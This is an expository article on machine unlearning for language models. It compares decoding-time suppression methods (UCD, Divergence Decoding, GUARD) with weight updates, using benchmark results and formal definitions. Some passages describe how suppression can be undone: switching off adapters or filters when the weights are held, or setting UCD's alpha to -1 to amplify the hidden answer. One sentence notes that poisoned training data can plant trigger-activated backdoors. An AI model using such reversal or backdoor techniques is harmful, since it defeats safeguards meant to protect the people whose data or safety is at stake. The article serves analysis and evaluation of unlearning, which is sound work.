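# Suppressing a behavior at decoding time and removing it from a language model

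## What it means to suppress a behavior and what it means to remove it

Machine unlearning is the study of how to make a trained model lose something it learned in training. Interest grew from about 2016, when engineers began looking for a way to honor a person's "right to be forgotten" under European privacy law without discarding the whole model. Researchers now also try to remove private records, copyrighted books, dangerous knowledge and unwanted behaviors from large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) counted 428 papers on unlearning posted to one preprint server between January and early December 2024, more than in all earlier years together.

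Saying that a behavior is "gone" from a language model can mean that the model no longer produces the text in question, or that it no longer holds whatever made that text possible. An operator can achieve the first without changing the model, for instance by deleting offending words before a reader sees them. Many methods published as unlearning work in roughly this way, and others attach a small extra module to an otherwise unchanged model. Whether either approach can achieve the second depends on how a model produces text and where each method acts.

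### From weights to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusted until the model predicted its training text well. The model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which combines them using its own weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The model computes new activations for each prompt, while its weights stay the same between conversations.

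The last layer outputs one score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*, where z_i is the logit of token *i*. Decoding then picks one token, either by taking the one with the highest logit or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

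Changes at decoding time can greatly alter a model's output without changing its weights. Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the operator subtracts 4 from the first logit, the probabilities become about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. A decoder that always takes the highest-scoring token will now never pick the first one, but a decoder that samples will still pick it about one time in nine. Anyone who can undo the subtraction can fully restore the old behavior.

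The common interventions sit at different points on this chain.

| Intervention | Where it acts | Original weights | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter or added instruction | The prompt, before the first layer | Unchanged | Sending the prompt without it |
| Adapter | The activations, between or within layers | Unchanged | Switching the module off |
| Logit adjustment | The scores, before decoding | Unchanged | Decoding from the original logits |
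| Output filter | The finished text | Unchanged | Reading the text before the filter |
| Weight update | The weights themselves | Changed | No switch; further training may do it |

An adapter is a small trainable module that adds to the computation of a frozen model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that deactivating such a module can bring supposedly unlearned content back, even though an adapter looks more like a change to the model than a filter does. (In a different design, engineers confine sensitive data to an adapter during training so that they can later delete or retrain the adapter.) Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe methods that act only while the model is running as "external filters" because they leave the weights unchanged.

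Only a weight update could remove something that training put into the original weights. But changing the weights does not by itself establish that the target is gone, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

### Four things people want gone

Researchers describe an unlearning request with three terms. The forget set is the part of the training data whose effect should disappear, and the retain set is the data whose effect should stay. The retrained reference is the model that the same training would have produced from the retain set alone. It gives "as if the model had never seen the data" a concrete meaning, which formal definitions make precise. Training this reference for a large model usually costs too much, so researchers tend to use substitutes.

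These terms suit some requests much better than others, because people ask for at least four different things.

The first is the influence of particular training data. Suppose a man asks a company to remove his blog posts from its model. The posts are "removed" if the model is as it would have been without them. If the retain set includes a newspaper article that quotes one of the posts, a model retrained without the posts may well repeat the quotation, and so may a correctly unlearned model. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They also accept that anything general the model learned only because of the posts must be removed too, however useful it is.

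When the target is a piece of knowledge, "removed" means that the model no longer contains it, whichever documents supplied it. A woman who wants her phone number removed from a chatbot, for example, wants it gone regardless of its source. The operator may not know every record that contained the number, and Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set chosen for convenience can omit records that contributed. Some knowledge does not appear in any single record. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained on two statements, that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model may be able to infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but there is no sentence stating this to delete from the data. It can also be unclear which related facts should be removed. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must lose "Paris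 is the capital of France" should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France.

An ability is spread even more widely. Writing convincing scam emails, for example, draws on ordinary letters, grammar, and a sense of what makes people hurry. Removing an ability has to mean that the model fails at new cases of the task, including cases unlike anything in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a mathematical reasoning dataset that its developer had no right to use. The model could refuse every problem in the dataset and still solve other hard problems better because it was trained on that data. The forget set for an ability can also become unreasonably large. For example, Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry curriculum is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules.

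Finally, the behavior may be a tendency, such as a homework helper's habit of flattering students by praising every essay. The model should keep the concept of flattery, which it needs if a student asks about a flatterer in a play. "Removed" means only that the habit no longer shows, both in situations that testers tried and in ones they did not. Suppression comes closer to meeting the whole request here than in the other cases. But tests can miss a tendency. An attacker who plants doctored examples in the training data can create a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, and the model will show no sign of it in tests that lack the trigger.

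### Two ways of drawing the line

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression by what a method acts on and what it can guarantee. They define removal as eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the weights. The sure way to do this is to delete the examples and train a new model, or to organize training in advance so that only part of it has to be repeated. Suppression only makes unwanted outputs less likely. They count filters as suppression, along with most of the extra training that researchers call unlearning, because such training doesn't guarantee anything about what is left in the model.

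Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by intention. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the model's internal knowledge or trace of the forget set. Suppression-intended methods restrict the model's output but may leave the material encoded in the model. The second group includes prompts, adapters, logit adjustments and training a model to answer "I don't know".

The two schemes classify gradient ascent, probably the best-known unlearning method, differently. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more likely, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less likely. The method counts as removal if judged by its intention, but as suppression if judged by what it can guarantee. Yoon and colleagues also classify it as suppression, and Ren and colleagues come close to that view. They find no theory that guarantees removal by gradient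 ascent, and they interpret the experiments as showing that it trains a model to give wrong answers whenever material from the forget set appears in the prompt.

It seems better to use "suppress" and "remove" for results than for aims. A behavior is suppressed when the model rarely or never produces it, though the information or ability behind it may remain in the weights. Removal is a stronger claim, and it needs to specify what was removed: the influence of some data, a piece of knowledge, or an ability.

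### Why neither guarantees the other

The chain above shows that suppression can leave information in the weights. Bogen and colleagues add that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to identify him, so somebody probably trained it on material about him. The system around the generating model would then contain information about Spiderman even if the model itself had none.

Deleting information from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model won't output it. Suppose a company deletes every record containing a certain phone number and trains a new model from scratch. The new model still learns what phone numbers look like, and it may produce that very number. Similarly, a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman may still learn what he looks like from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, and the colors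 red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose.

Besides these thought experiments, Bogen and colleagues give a real example: CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licenses. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs, some from Disney World. When prompted with the character's name, the model produces a recognizable Mickey. We can't tell from one image model how often this happens with text, but image and text models both generalize from the data that remains.

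A user can also supply information that the model lacks. Someone who types a neighbor's age, address and circumstances into a prompt may get a plausible inference about the neighbor's health from a model that never saw the neighbor's records, because the model learned from data about similar people. Bogen and colleagues list two further mismatches: controlling a model's outputs doesn't control what people do with them, and both removal and suppression tend to affect things that nobody targeted.

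Which remedy helps depends on the complaint. A filter does little for a person who objects that a company used her data without consent, and retraining without her data may not help if she objects to what strangers can read about her.

### What a person can reach

Whether suppression is good enough also depends on who is trying to get around it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. Black-box access lets a person send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token log-probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). A slightly different division into four is more useful for judging unlearning.

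- Text output only. This is the position of an ordinary chatbot user. The user cannot switch off a filter, an adapter or a logit adjustment, and can only look for prompts that get past it.
- Logits. Some companies that host models return the top logits or log-probabilities along with the text. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that the cutoff varies, and that a service may return only the top five tokens. A token that decoding never picks can still show up in such a list as the runner-up.
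- A fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a copy of the model on them and keeps the weights. The customer cannot inspect anything but can change what the model does.
- The full weights. Whoever holds them can run the model without any filter or logit adjustment, leave out a separate adapter, read the activations and retrain at will.

The last group includes the operator, everyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), and anyone who steals a closed one. Bogen and colleagues point out that open-weight models cannot enforce system-level guardrails on their own, so each developer who builds on one has to add them again. At the other end of the scale, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says only that behavioral suppression holds against black-box adversaries "under standard conditions", which may not cover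 unusual prompts.

### Three benchmarks

Most of the published results on unlearning come from a handful of shared tests, and three of them recur constantly.

*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), trained models on 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, then tested methods for unlearning 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, a model trained without the chosen ones can serve as a retrained reference. The main score compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference favor true answers over false ones.

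*MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation; Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as forget sets. It scores methods on verbatim copying, factual recall, detectable traces of the training data, general usefulness, performance under large unlearning requests, and performance under repeated ones. The test for traces compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, whereas the tests for copying and recall simply count a lower score on the forget set as better.

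*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A method does well if it lowers the model's accuracy on these questions while preserving its general knowledge. The benchmark doesn't compare the model with one retrained without the relevant data, so a good score shows that the model answers fewer of these questions correctly, but not whether the influence of any training data is gone.

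Only TOFU bases its main score on a comparison with a retrained model, which helps show whether the training influence was removed. Yoon and colleagues found later papers that use TOFU without the retrained model. In those papers, a method can score well by keeping the model from giving the expected answer.

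## How decoding-time unlearning works and how it scores on benchmarks

Some decoding-time unlearning methods shift the logits of all tokens at every step. Others detect prompts about the forget set and then block particular words. On TOFU and MUSE, several of these methods come closer than the usual weight updates to the reference model retrained without the forget set.

### Steering a large model with two small ones

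Small models take little compute to train, with or without the forget set. If learning the forget set shifts a small model's predictions in some direction, it probably shifted the large model's predictions in a similar direction. The operator can then estimate the shift from small models and subtract it from the large model's predictions during decoding.

Contrastive decoding, which dates from 2023, compares two models' predictions to improve generated text. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison for unlearning. The method starts with two identical copies of a small model and adds the difference between their logits, initially zero, to the logits of the large model. One copy is then trained until the large model, with this adjustment, stops giving the forget-set answers. On TOFU, with gradient ascent as the training method,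 the adjusted model had a utility score of 48.6, compared with 32.7 when gradient ascent was applied directly to the large model and 62.9 for the retrained reference. But its behavior on the forget set still differed from the reference's. TOFU's statistical test gave a value of 0.000004, and any value below 0.05 indicates a detectable difference.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, train the small models more simply. Their method, Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding, has five steps.

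1. Take a small model that never saw the forget set.
2. Fine-tune one copy of it on the forget set and another copy on the retain set. These are the auxiliary models, or helpers.
3. During generation, give the same text to the large model and to both helpers.
4. For every possible next token *y*, compute log P_new(y) = log P(y) − α × [log A_forget(y) − log A_clean(y)]. P is the large model's probability, A_forget and A_clean are the helpers' probabilities, and α is a positive number that the operator chooses.
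5. Turn the results into probabilities that add up to 1, and pick a token in the usual way.

The formula lowers a token's score if the forget-trained helper scores it higher than the clean helper does, and raises it if the forget-trained helper scores it lower. If the helpers agree, as they should on most unrelated text, the scores barely change. The method needs the large model's logits but not its weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the output would match the retrained reference exactly if the helpers' differences were proportional to the large model's own, a condition they don't expect to hold strictly in practice.

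### An example with three answers

For example, the forget set might contain the biography of an invented novelist born in Lisbon, and a user might ask where she was born. If each town is a single token, all other tokens are ignored, and α is 1, subtracting the logarithms amounts to multiplying the large model's probability for each town by the clean helper's and dividing by the forget-trained helper's.

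| | Lisbon | Porto | Braga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Forget-trained helper | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Clean helper | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Large × clean ÷ forget-trained | 0.080 | 0.282 | 0.188 |
| Divided by their total, 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Porto is now the most likely answer, but a decoder that samples will still pick Lisbon about one time in seven. Porto is still one and a half times as likely as Braga, because the helpers change the probability of both by the same factor.

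The result depends heavily on α. With α at 0.5, Lisbon keeps a probability of 0.45 and is still the top answer, while at 2 its probability falls below 0.01. Setting α to 0 immediately restores it to 0.80, since no weight has changed. Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried a one-sided variant that only lowers scores, which would leave Lisbon at 0.29 in this example.

The same thing happens with a real TOFU question, which asks for the full name of an author born in Baku on April 13, 1970. The unmodified model answers "Elvin Mammadov". The retrained reference makes up the name "Leyla Qasimova", and UCD gives the same name. A model trained with gradient ascent repeats the word "story" over and over.

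### Divergence Decoding

*Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026, ICML) describes two ways of using a pair of helpers. The linear form is the same calculation as UCD, written with logits instead of log-probabilities. It gives the same results as UCD because a model's logits and log-probabilities differ by the same constant for every token, and the softmax cancels that constant.

The rank form replaces the subtraction with a ban. For every token, the program subtracts the clean helper's logit from the forget-trained helper's. It then sets the large model's logit to minus infinity for the *k* tokens with the largest differences, so no decoder can choose them. In the example, a *k* of 1 would eliminate Lisbon and leave Porto at 0.6 and Braga at 0.4. Lisbon would be banned however confident the large model was in it. However, the rule bans *k* tokens at every step, even in conversations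 unrelated to the forget set.

Merchant and Levy evaluated a softer version. Infinite values would have made their privacy measurements meaningless, so they gave the *k* selected tokens the *k*th-largest logit from the original distribution. These tokens can still be sampled.

Merchant and Levy also choose the helpers' training data differently for the two benchmarks. On MUSE, they train one helper only on the forget set and the other only on the retain set, as in UCD. On TOFU, they train one helper on both sets and the other on the retain set alone. TOFU's retain set is about nine times as large as its forget set, so helpers trained on one set each would differ for reasons unrelated to the invented authors.

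The steering can also move into the weights. Merchant and Levy freeze the linear system and use it as a "teacher". They then train the original large model on the forget set to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is called distillation. The resulting model runs without helpers, and it counts as a weight update rather than a decoding-time method. Before training it, Merchant and Levy measured which layers the training signal would change most, and found the peak in the middle of the network, where earlier work suggests that models often store facts. They conclude that distillation is more than a patch on the last layers. That seems right as far as it goes, but the measurement tells us where training pushes on the weights, and nothing about how much of the original information survives the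 push. (The student here starts from the original weights. Distilling into fresh weights is a different procedure.)

### Detecting a prompt and blocking the answer

Other methods act only when a prompt seems to concern the forget set. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first runs a small classifier on the large model's activations to decide whether the prompt concerns something to be forgotten. If so, it searches the stored forget set for the answer most similar to the prompt. A second language model then picks out the phrases in that answer that must not appear in the output.

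GUARD then generates text by beam search, which extends several candidate continuations in parallel and keeps the best ones. It discards a continuation if its ending matches a forbidden phrase or if its last word is too close in meaning to one, as scored by a separate model. Less similar words receive a smaller penalty. Both checks are needed. On the task of unlearning 1% of TOFU, the value of the statistical test fell from 0.16 to 0.05 without the phrase matching and to 0.003 without the similarity check. The drop without the similarity check makes sense because phrase matching doesn't block paraphrases.

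In *Decoding-Unlearning*, Pu, Shi and colleagues (2026) present SEGUE, a method in which a probe looks for questions about the concepts to be unlearned. Decoding then uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, to steer away from the known answer. The aim, which they call "controllable non-factual generation", is a fluent answer that isn't true. SEGUE needs no further training of the large model. Pu and colleagues report that it does better than most earlier methods of this kind on MUSE, WMDP and RWKU, the last of which tests knowledge about real entities.

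### Why zero is the wrong target

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested UCD on the news part of MUSE, using Llama2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, and two helper models with 7 billion each. The news articles are newer than Llama2's training data, so the helpers could start from a small model that had never seen them. The researchers left out the Harry Potter part because they had no such model for the books. The scores below are averages over three runs. The last column shows MUSE's test for detectable traces of the training data, where 0 is ideal and large positive or negative values are bad.

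| | Verbatim copying, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 0 |
| UCD, α = 1 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 9.6 |
| UCD, α = 0.5 | 26.9 | 41.0 | 45.7 | −99.9 |
| UCD, α = 0.01 | 57.0 | 44.3 | 42.6 | −100 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Negative preference optimization with retain data | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 64.6 |

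(Negative preference optimization is a weight update that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers.)

A model can score too low on the forget set. Gradient ascent scores 0 there, but it also scores 0 on the retain set because it has destroyed the model. The retrained reference scores 38.1 on questions about articles it never read, presumably because it can work out some answers from related articles and guess others, so a model that gets every one of these questions wrong is behaving abnormally. An outsider could use this abnormality to work out what the operator wanted to hide, and the trace test detects it in both of the weight updates in the table.

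Merchant and Levy give a practical reason to avoid unlearning too much. An analyst might have a model unlearn the 2008 financial crisis to test how it would have invested beforehand. If a reasonable observer at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, the model's estimate should be close to 20%. A model that has unlearned too much would give a lower estimate, biasing the test in the opposite direction from a model that still knew about the crisis.

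By this standard, UCD does very well at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the knowledge scores are within about three points of the reference and verbatim copying is within six, but the trace test gives nearly its worst possible value. Someone looking only at the answers could therefore think that unlearning was almost complete.

Whether GUARD succeeds depends on the standard used. On the same news articles, with a 7-billion-weight Llama2, it scored 4.3 for verbatim copying and 4.9 for knowledge of the forget set, where the retrained reference scored 20.8 and 33.1. Deng and colleagues count both scores as successes because they are below the reference, but they are so far below it that GUARD's answers would be easy to tell from those of a model that had never seen the articles. Its trace score was 109.6. Knowledge of the retain set stayed at 55.2, as expected of a method that does nothing unless its classifier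 is triggered.

### Results on TOFU

Merchant and Levy tested their methods and twelve others on unlearning 10% of TOFU's authors. The main model had 8 billion weights and the helpers 1 billion each. They used the metrics from OpenUnlearning, a software package for comparing methods, which differ from TOFU's original main score. Higher is better in every column, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so one very low score lowers it sharply.

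| | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained reference | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
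| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| GUARD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

The linear form scores almost the same as the reference on all four measures. The rank form has the highest overall score, but it isn't clear what beating the reference means, since the reference is supposed to be the ideal. The rank form gains its extra points by forgetting more than a model that never saw the authors. That may be an advantage for someone who wants to keep certain facts out of the model's output, but the linear form is better if the model should behave as if it had never seen the data. The distilled model scores somewhat lower than its teacher but higher than every earlier method in the comparison.

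GUARD's score of 0.02 is odd, because Deng and colleagues report good TOFU results for it. With a 7-billion-weight model and 1% of the authors, they measured an overlap of 0.39 between GUARD's answers and the true ones, compared with 0.41 for the retrained reference and 0.99 for the untouched model. Merchant and Levy don't explain the discrepancy. One possible explanation is that many TOFU scores depend on the probability the model assigns to a given answer, whereas GUARD intervenes in the search for an answer and may leave those probabilities unchanged. Another is that the classifier did not react to the prompts. In either case, a method's rank on a benchmark can depend heavily on whether the test measures text or probabilities.

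An experiment by Deng and colleagues also supports this. When they made GUARD forbid every word of the stored answer instead of only the key phrases, the overlap with the true answers dropped from 0.39 to 0.02, far below the reference. TOFU's main score, a statistical test, stayed at 0.16 despite this large change in what the system wrote.

Divergence Decoding's results on MUSE are more mixed. Merchant and Levy report a small improvement over the best earlier methods on knowledge of the forget set, and a weaker result on verbatim copying, where simple filters and classifiers do well. They suggest that helpers are most useful when a question requires some understanding, which isn't needed to stop the model from reciting a passage. The results for their smallest helpers fit this explanation. These trigram models, which predict each token from the two before it using little more than counts,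 worked surprisingly well in some MUSE settings but failed almost completely on TOFU.

Memorization may be another reason. When a large model has memorized a passage, it gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. In the three-answer example, if the large model had given Lisbon 0.998 and the other towns 0.001 each, the same two helpers would have reduced Lisbon only to 0.955. A linear correction that is strong enough for ordinary knowledge can be much too weak for a memorized sentence, while a ban doesn't depend on the large model's confidence. Merchant and Levy did find that the rank form works better than the linear one on verbatim copying. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block and Shakkottai (2026) address a related problem. They show that steering a frozen model with a classifier can fail when the forget set is sharply concentrated, and they flatten the model's most confident predictions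 before applying the correction.

### Choosing the helpers and the strength

These scores depend on the choice of α, which is harder to make outside a benchmark. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried four values and reported the best one, which was 0.5 or 1 on TOFU and 1 on MUSE. Merchant and Levy's best value on TOFU was 1.5 with the 1-billion-weight helpers and 1.2 with helpers three times as large, and on MUSE questions it was 0.8. When they raised α from 1.5 to 2 on TOFU, the forgetting score rose from 0.56 to 0.65, but the privacy score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. The experimenters could find the best value because they had a retrained reference model to compare with. An operator would normally lack one, since having it would make the method unnecessary.

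A clean helper may not exist either. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried replacing it with a model trained by negative preference optimization. Their MUSE figures don't really support their claim that UCD still improved results. Knowledge of the retain set fell to 28.1, from 34.3 for the substitute alone, and knowledge of the forget set moved further from the reference. The one-sided variant did better, scoring 39.3 on the retain set.

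The helpers should also split text into tokens the same way as the large model. Merchant and Levy built a translation table for helpers from other model families. The best cross-family combination scored 0.59 overall on TOFU, below gradient ascent, though they describe the results as competitive.

### What it costs to run

Decoding-time unlearning leaves the large model's weights unchanged but requires extra computation for every token. If the large model has N weights and each of the two helpers has n, the helpers increase computation by a fraction of about 2n/N. Two helpers of 1 billion weights each add 20% to the computation needed to run a 10-billion-weight model. By the same formula, Suriyakumar and colleagues' MUSE setup, which uses two 7-billion-weight helpers for a 13-billion-weight model, slightly more than doubles the computation. Trigram helpers add almost none.

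When Merchant and Levy ran the helpers on separate processors in parallel with the large model, generation time grew by less than 0.1% for most combinations of models.

UCD took less hardware to prepare than gradient ascent but more to run. For a model with 70 billion weights, Suriyakumar and colleagues needed two mid-range processors to train UCD's helpers, whereas gradient ascent took eight high-end ones. Running the finished system took four high-end processors for UCD and one for the gradient-ascent model. Whether to distill depends on how much text the system will produce. With a 10-billion-weight model, 1-billion-weight helpers and ten passes over the forget set, Merchant and Levy's formula implies that distillation reduces total computation once the system has processed about 160 times as many tokens as the forget set contains.

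### What the system still contains

A UCD system includes the original large model, which retains whatever it learned from the forget set, and a helper trained on the forget set to make the unlearning possible. This helper must have learned the material well, since Lisbon's probability falls in the example only because the helper ranks it so highly. After a request to forget the novelist's biography, the operator therefore has two models that contain it instead of one, and deleting the helper would disable the unlearning.

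Someone with access to the original model and both helpers can set α to −1, which makes the formula amplify what it was meant to suppress and raises Lisbon's probability from 0.80 to 0.99. A thief could therefore extract the suppressed answer more easily from the whole system than from the original model alone.

GUARD doesn't train a forget-set helper, but it stores the answers to look them up. Huang and colleagues object to an earlier method that placed sensitive examples in the prompt, arguing that keeping such a list defeats the purpose of privacy protection. This objection also applies to GUARD. Huang and colleagues' own method partly avoids the problem, because it trains a helper to steer away from the forget set and needs no stored list afterwards, but the large model still has the information.

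Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a formal definition of unlearning suited to generative language models. A common strict definition requires the updated weights to match those of a retrained model, but their method has no updated weights to compare. They also warn that misrepresenting UCD as "a form of permanent data deletion" could create accountability problems.

Merchant and Levy argue more confidently that in many practical cases, including right-to-be-forgotten requests, changing the weights is unnecessary and harms the model's usefulness more than decoding-time suppression does. Their evidence supports the claim about usefulness, but it is much less clear that it supports the claim about erasure requests, since a person who asks a company to erase her data may reasonably expect the company not to train a new model on it.

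Their financial application is more convincing. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter model suggest companies for takeovers and used helpers to suppress deals it had memorized. The model then named those deals significantly less often. Suppression is enough for this task because an analyst who wants to test the model's predictions rather than its recall has no reason to get around the helpers.

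### What a good score establishes

A benchmark such as TOFU tests the whole system with the helpers running. A score close to the retrained reference is good evidence that a user who sees only text will get roughly what a retrained model would have written on questions like those in the test. Most weight updates don't achieve this, and it may be what the operator of an ordinary chatbot cares about most.

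The evidence is weaker when people use the model differently from how it was tested. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most evaluations still use greedy decoding, which always takes the top token. In the example above, greedy decoding would never output Lisbon, which still has a probability of 0.15. Merchant and Levy did test repeated sampling, and their distilled model matched the reference.

Benchmark scores like these don't measure what a model's weights contain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which covers a range of unlearning methods, reports that models can pass TOFU, MUSE and WMDP while their activations still encode the answers. For UCD and the undistilled forms of Divergence Decoding, no experiment is needed to show this, because the large model computes the same activations and original logits for a given text whether or not the helpers are running.

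## What formal definitions of unlearning require

TOFU compares an unlearned system with one retrained model. The formal definitions behind such comparisons are stricter because they consider the whole distribution of models that retraining could have produced. Some definitions require everything the operator stores to match, while others apply only to what the operator releases, so a method that keeps the original weights could satisfy the latter.

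### Exact unlearning

When a participant withdraws from UK Biobank, a medical database with half a million participants, UK Biobank emails researchers to ask them to stop using that person's data. One such email prompted Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, to work out what a withdrawal should mean for a model already trained on the data.

Training on the same data can produce different models because the starting weights and the order of examples vary. Exact unlearning is therefore defined by the probability distribution over models. An unlearning procedure is exact if this distribution is the same as it would be after retraining from scratch, with the same training procedure, on all the data except the forget set (the examples to be removed). If retraining would produce model X 70% of the time and model Y 30% of the time, exact unlearning must produce them in the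 same proportions. A procedure that always returned X would fail, even though retraining can produce X.

Retraining from scratch automatically meets this definition, so Ginart and colleagues treat the problem as how to delete data with less computation. They count stored metadata, such as partial computations saved to speed up later deletions, as part of the model, so the equality must hold for the metadata too.

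Exact deletion sometimes changes very little. One such algorithm sorts data points into clusters and rounds each cluster's center to a grid during training. After a deletion request, it checks whether the rounded centers would have been different without the deleted point. If not, it updates the metadata and leaves the centers unchanged.

### Approximate unlearning

For most models, no cheap procedure matches retraining exactly. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small difference, which they measure in the same way as differential privacy, a standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. Let U be the model after unlearning and R the retrained model, both random. For every set T of possible models, they require

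P(U is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in T) + δ,

and the same inequality with U and R exchanged. Here e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases in which the ratio goes over the limit. Setting both to 0 gives exact unlearning.

For example, T could be the set of all models that name Lisbon as the novelist's birthplace. Suppose retraining produces such a model with probability 0.20. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, unlearning must produce one with a probability between 0.181 and 0.221. With δ = 0.01, the range widens to between 0.172 and 0.231. The value of δ matters more for models that retraining would never produce. If no retrained model could recite a private letter, a δ of 0.01 would still allow unlearning to produce a model that can recite it up to one time in a hundred, so a useful δ has to be tiny.

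ε can also be read as a limit on how confidently an observer who sees all the weights can tell whether the model came from unlearning or from retraining. If the observer starts at even odds and δ is 0, their confidence in either answer can rise to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1. The limit is 73% when ε is 1 and 99.3% when ε is 5, so a guarantee with an ε of 5 is formally valid but very weak.

Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data, so closeness isn't enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a separate weight for each record, where training moves a weight away from zero only if its record is in the data. If an update shrinks one of these weights from 5 to 0.001, anyone who reads it can still tell that the record was there, because retraining would have left it at 0. Their method takes one large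 corrective step toward the retrained solution and masks the remaining error with randomness added during the original training. Their proof covers linear models with convex losses, which have a single best setting of the weights. A language model's loss isn't convex, so the proof doesn't apply.

The approximate definition also permits leaving the model unchanged if the training procedure is already differentially private, because removing one record would barely have changed the distribution of models. Guo and colleagues accept this, reasoning that a model that never memorized a record has nothing to remove. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) disagree in *Machine Unlearning*, arguing that forgetting requires a record to contribute nothing at all, whereas differential privacy only keeps the contribution small.

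### What the operator publishes and what it keeps

Both definitions so far concern the model itself. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) separates the model that the operator stores from the version that outsiders see. Its basic method, again for convex losses, handles a stream of deletion requests.

1. Train the model by gradient descent until its weights are within a known distance of the best possible ones.
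2. Store these weights. Add random noise to a copy, and publish the copy.
3. When someone asks for a deletion, drop the record and run a few more steps of gradient descent on the remaining data, starting from the stored weights.
4. Store the result, and publish a new copy with fresh noise.

The publishing function turns the stored model into the public one, here by adding noise. Neel and colleagues require the published version of the updated model to be indistinguishable, within ε and δ, from the published version of a retrained model. The stored weights, called the "secret state", don't have to meet this requirement.

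A model with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose retraining would give 2.000, the quick update gives 2.003, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The two published versions overlap almost completely. By the formula Neel and colleagues use, ε is about 0.29 when δ is 0.00001. But an employee who opens the stored file sees 2.003 and can tell that the model wasn't retrained.

Neel and colleagues call an unlearning procedure "perfect" if it also works without a secret state. Each update in a perfect procedure starts from the last published weights, so the operator can discard the noise-free weights, and everything carried forward meets the guarantee. This requires extra computation because the noise moves each starting point away from the best weights. Neel and colleagues prove that their method can be perfect for strongly convex losses, but could not usefully extend this result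 to losses that are merely convex. They acknowledge that a secret state requires additional trust in the security of the training system.

Chourasia and Shah (2022) argue in *Forget Unlearning* that this trust is misplaced. They show that a stored state influenced by deleted records can leak those records over a series of releases, even if each release would pass the test by itself. Their definition prohibits such a state.

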